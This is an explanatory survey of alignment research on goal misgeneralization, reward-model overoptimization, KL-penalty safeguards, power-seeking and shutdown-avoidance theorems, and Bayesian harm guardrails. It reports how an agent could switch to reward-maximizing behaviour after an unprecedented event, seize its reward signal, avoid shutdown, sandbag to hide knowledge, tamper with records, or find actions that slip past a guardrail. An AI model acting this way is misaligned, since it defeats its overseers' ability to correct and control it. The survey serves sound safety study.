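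A system can score perfectly on its training tasks and still behave in unintended ways elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for avoiding obstacles and reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the network generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal.

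Here, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" explain every training reward equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. Which goal the network learns then depends on the biases of its architecture and training method. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape, although its training rewards favoured neither.

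Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun network much more likely to pursue the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how common such revealing levels have to be. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one training maze out of 1,000, and returns run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average return, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best average can produce it. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after training, and missing it lowers the return by 0.8 each time, the same mouse loses 0.72 on average.

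Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an agent within 0.001 of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within 0.001 of the best return on any mixture of the same mazes. This guarantee is much better than the one the average provides, but it requires that the adversary can present mazes with the cheese away from the corner and that the reward is correct in them. The basic theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole maze.

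In experiments with three maze games, agents trained in the ordinary way on a fixed mixture of levels pursued the wrong goal in two games until about 10% of the levels were revealing. In the third, 1% was enough. Training with the most advanced adversary, which edited levels and was given the exact best achievable return, produced the intended behaviour in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. Real training would have to estimate that return. In a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used the best score so far as the estimate. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the revealing levels, so its regret estimates there were too low.

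Greater competence doesn't necessarily help with this problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a model of reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, a more accurate world model can make matters worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

### Recovering a goal from behaviour

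In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, the observer can recover an agent's world model because the observer gives the agent its goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers an agent's goal from its choices and a world model. An observer who has only the choices can confuse beliefs with goals. For example, someone who bets on tails may think tails is likelier and want to win, or think heads is likelier and want to lose.

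Knowing the world model still isn't enough if the agent makes systematic mistakes, as people and language models do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a way of behaving, and it contains all the person's biases. Suppose a person always chooses tea over coffee. At least three descriptions fit:

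- the person likes tea better and picks the better drink;
- the person likes coffee better and picks the worse drink;
- the person has no preference and picks tea out of habit.

Observing the person in more situations doesn't eliminate any of these, because someone can extend each description to cover whatever the person does next.

Preferring the simplest description does not rule out the second or third. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. The second description reverses both the reward function and the planner of the first, which takes only a few extra symbols, so the two are about equally simple. The third is close to the simplest possible. Every description has to determine the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself, and adding "no preferences" to that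 program makes it almost no longer.

A realistic description also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity would favour descriptions that nobody would accept. They argue for this last step without proving it, since "realistic" has no formal definition. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right description is very short.

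An observer therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and can't get them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people share many of these assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about one another's motives. Researchers who fit a utility function to a language model's answers also assume a rule for how it makes errors. Unlike someone watching a person, they can inspect and edit the network, but they would still have to decide which internal quantity to treat as its goal.

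### Optimizing an approximate reward

Developers often teach a language model a goal indirectly. They collect people's comparisons of pairs of outputs, train a reward model to predict them, then train the language model to score well on the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a reward model that is accurate on average can still lead to large regret. Optimization pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. If those outputs were rare in the original comparisons, the errors on them barely lowered the reward model's average accuracy.

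*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible outputs, whose probabilities before optimization are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature. Suppose the acceptabilities are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and only the third output has the feature, so the rewards are 0.42, 0.30 and 0.64. Before optimization, reward and acceptability are positively correlated, so the reward model looks useful.

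Optimization multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The number λ sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities, so a smaller λ means stronger optimization.

| Optimization | Probability of the rare output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.596 |
| Mild (λ = 0.2) | 7% | 0.612 |
| Strong (λ = 0.05) | 75% | 0.470 |

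Mild optimization helps because it mostly shifts probability from the second output to the first, but strong optimization selects the output the reward model overrates. The reward model is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use its accuracy on the original outputs to determine how much optimization is safe.

### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

The penalty in this example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities. Developers use the same penalty to keep a language model close to a base model that only predicts text. They hope that a system close to a predictor of human behaviour will do nothing that people would not do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this safeguard can fail even when the predictor is an ideal Bayesian.

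One problem is that the divergence is not symmetric. Training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving low probability to things people do, but only lightly for giving some probability to things they never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. This adds only 0.0145 bits per prediction to the imitator's expected loss. An agent that matches the imitator exactly, and so takes the action 1% of the time, receives no penalty even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

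The problem is worse in new situations, where an imitator that considers many hypotheses can rule out little. Cohen and colleagues study an imitator whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that make predictions, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of length. For every program that predicts the imitated people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and from then on predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. No amount of data from before the event can change the odds between the two programs, because both fit it equally well.

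If the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the programs that contain it keep about a millionth of the total probability. If the imitator chose the actions, it would switch about one time in a million. An agent that maximizes reward can wait for the event and switch deliberately, and its total divergence from the imitator is then at most 20 bits, however long it continues. The 20-bit figure is only an illustration, and code that searches for reward-maximizing behaviour might be much longer.

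More training data helps very little. An event is no longer unprecedented once it has occurred, but other simple events keep occurring for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument becomes a safety concern if earning nearly maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal. They consider this plausible for advanced agents.

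Current systems are too weak to test the whole argument, so the researchers tested whether an agent can adopt a simple but unhumanlike behaviour while diverging little from the imitator. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral was both the student and the imitator. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, scored by another model. Over a 256-token conversation, the teacher could diverge from the imitator by at most 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

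With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as a neutral 0.5, and empty turns left room for many more of these scores. The teacher used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, the imitator predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher also tended toward silence but could not keep the student silent every time. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified model a better teacher than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

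A divergence of ten nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to a student's remarks with repeated silence even that often. They also found that silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, although the average divergence per token was smaller. A small divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent behaves like the model it started from.

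The experiment supports only part of the theory. The silent policy was simple and earned a high reward, but the theory's explanation that it was simple because it was optimal is wrong. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian, although an ideal Bayesian would do well on its training objective.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues suggest a pessimistic imitator. Suppose three plausible models of the people being imitated give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them, while the pessimistic one uses the lowest, 0. Its probabilities can add up to less than 1, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible models is correct, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do, so an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the people. The researchers know of no practical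 way to compute such an imitator, so they have not tested one. They also accept that an agent tied to human behaviour might be less capable than an unrestricted one.

### Optimal agents and shutdown

An exactly optimal agent makes none of these approximation errors, but it is only as safe as its objective. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power, defined as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

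For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or move to one of three other states and stay there. If we assign any four different rewards to the four final states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the orders, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other three quarters. This requires no survival instinct, because staying on leaves three of the four outcomes available.

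Trained agents are rarely optimal, which limits what this result can predict about them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They show that retargetability is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies in a range of procedures, including some that learn from experience.

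Both results count reward functions, but developers don't choose among reward functions at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Such a goal can assign any rewards to states that never came up in training. Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or go to any of nine states that it can revisit indefinitely. If shutdown is best under a goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the nine states produces another goal that fits the training data. Under the new goal, the agent should stay on, because it can collect the high reward repeatedly. Each goal that favours shutdown has nine such counterparts, so at least 90% of the goals favour avoiding it. With n such states, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

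Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like to see relaxed. They assume that the agent has learned a goal and that training picked this goal at random from those that fit. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about the distant future, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The random choice is probably the least realistic assumption. Mingard and colleagues found that training favours some functions enormously over others, and a network that learned to comply with shutdown requests in training might well do so in new situations. The assumption about rewards also matters, because if every state except shutdown had a negative reward, an agent would do best to shut down as soon as possible.

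*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but argues that the idea has limited predictive value. In many situations, no option clearly gives the agent more power than the others. An agent might have to choose between more money and more legal authority, each of which is better for some goals. The prediction is stronger if the agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal. The power-seeking theorems are therefore a reason to worry about very capable agents with the wrong objective, but a poor guide to what today's systems will do in ordinary situations.

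### Inspecting an agent's world model

Richens and colleagues' method recovers an agent's world model from its choices, which they suggest could help researchers predict its behaviour in safety-critical settings. For example, a researcher could check what the agent's model predicts would happen if it disabled an alarm, without letting it do so. The theorem also implies that if nobody can learn to predict some part of the world accurately, no agent can be reliable at long sequences of goals there.

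In practice, the method needs an agent that accepts arbitrary goals and an environment with few states. It also assumes the agent tries to achieve the goals it receives. An agent that deliberately did badly on some goals could hide what it knows about the corresponding transitions.

The ideal Bayesian model helps researchers decide what to look for inside a network. Shai and colleagues probably would not have looked for a particular fractal in a transformer's activations if the theory of ideal prediction had not predicted it. A network's goal is harder to find this way, because the theory of belief states does not predict what a goal would look like.

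### Bounding the risk of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using Bayesian beliefs as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, a separate system estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate draws on many theories of the world, each with a posterior probability.

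Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and assign an action harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5. The posterior-weighted average is 0.062. If the third theory is true, this is about an eighth of the real risk. A cautious system would instead use the highest estimate among the plausible theories. The true probability of harm cannot exceed that estimate as long as the true theory counts as plausible.

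To decide which theories are plausible, Bengio and colleagues rank them by posterior. They keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of it and all the theories ranked above it. In the example, α = 0.05 keeps the third theory, because 0.1 is more than 0.05 × 1, while α = 0.2 drops it. They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped. This holds because evidence that the true theory generates is unlikely to lower its posterior much, and with probability at least 1 − δ that posterior never falls below δ times the prior.

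The guarantee does not require independent data, so it can cover an agent whose actions change what it sees. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues have a simpler rule, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. After enough data, this theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

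Both bounds assume that the system gives the true theory a prior above zero. The first also requires a low enough α, which is hard to choose without knowing that prior. If the prior is 0.001 and the developers accept a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.00005. A value this low lets many theories into the set, and a single alarming one is enough to block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding arms tend to be the most dangerous. The unknown values had 1,024 possible settings, and the agent updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average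 estimate, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many deaths when it permitted any action with a risk of up to 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. Limiting the risk of each action therefore doesn't limit the total risk. Cohen and colleagues found the same problem with limits on divergence per token.

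The cautious approach offers some protection against tampering. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs, and another predicts only whether the records will show it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories, so an ideal Bayesian keeps both. If tampering is harmful under the true theory, a guardrail that uses the highest estimate of harm will reject the first attempt.

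A practical version would probably use a neural network to estimate the posteriors, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem. The network could match the Bayesian posterior closely on average and still be wrong about the few actions that matter most. An agent under pressure to get actions approved would tend to find those actions, just as a language model finds outputs that its reward model overrates.

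### Whether theories of ideal agents help

Alignment researchers disagree about how much effort this kind of theory deserves. In a 2018 essay, *Realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo questioned the idea that rationality and intelligence have a simple, general theory. He contrasted momentum, which a short formula gives for any object, with biological fitness, which depends on many details of the organism and its surroundings. If intelligence resembles fitness, engineers may learn little about the systems they build from theorems about ideal agents, even if the theorems are correct.

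Cohen and colleagues concede that no one will ever run their idealized imitator, which considers every possible program. But they regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that if something goes wrong even there, developers should be wary as their systems become more careful and open-minded. This argument supports warnings better than guarantees. A proof that an ideal system is safe does not carry over to an approximation, because the approximation may fail in the cases that the proof relies on. The warning doesn't automatically carry over either. A network that doesn't consider strange hypotheses might avoid the failure that Cohen and colleagues describe, though it would probably have others.

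The ideal can also be useful to people who share Ngo's doubts, because the ways a network departs from it contain information about how the network works. For example, the distorted fractal that Piotrowski and colleagues found after a transformer's attention step was informative only because they could compare it with the exact beliefs.
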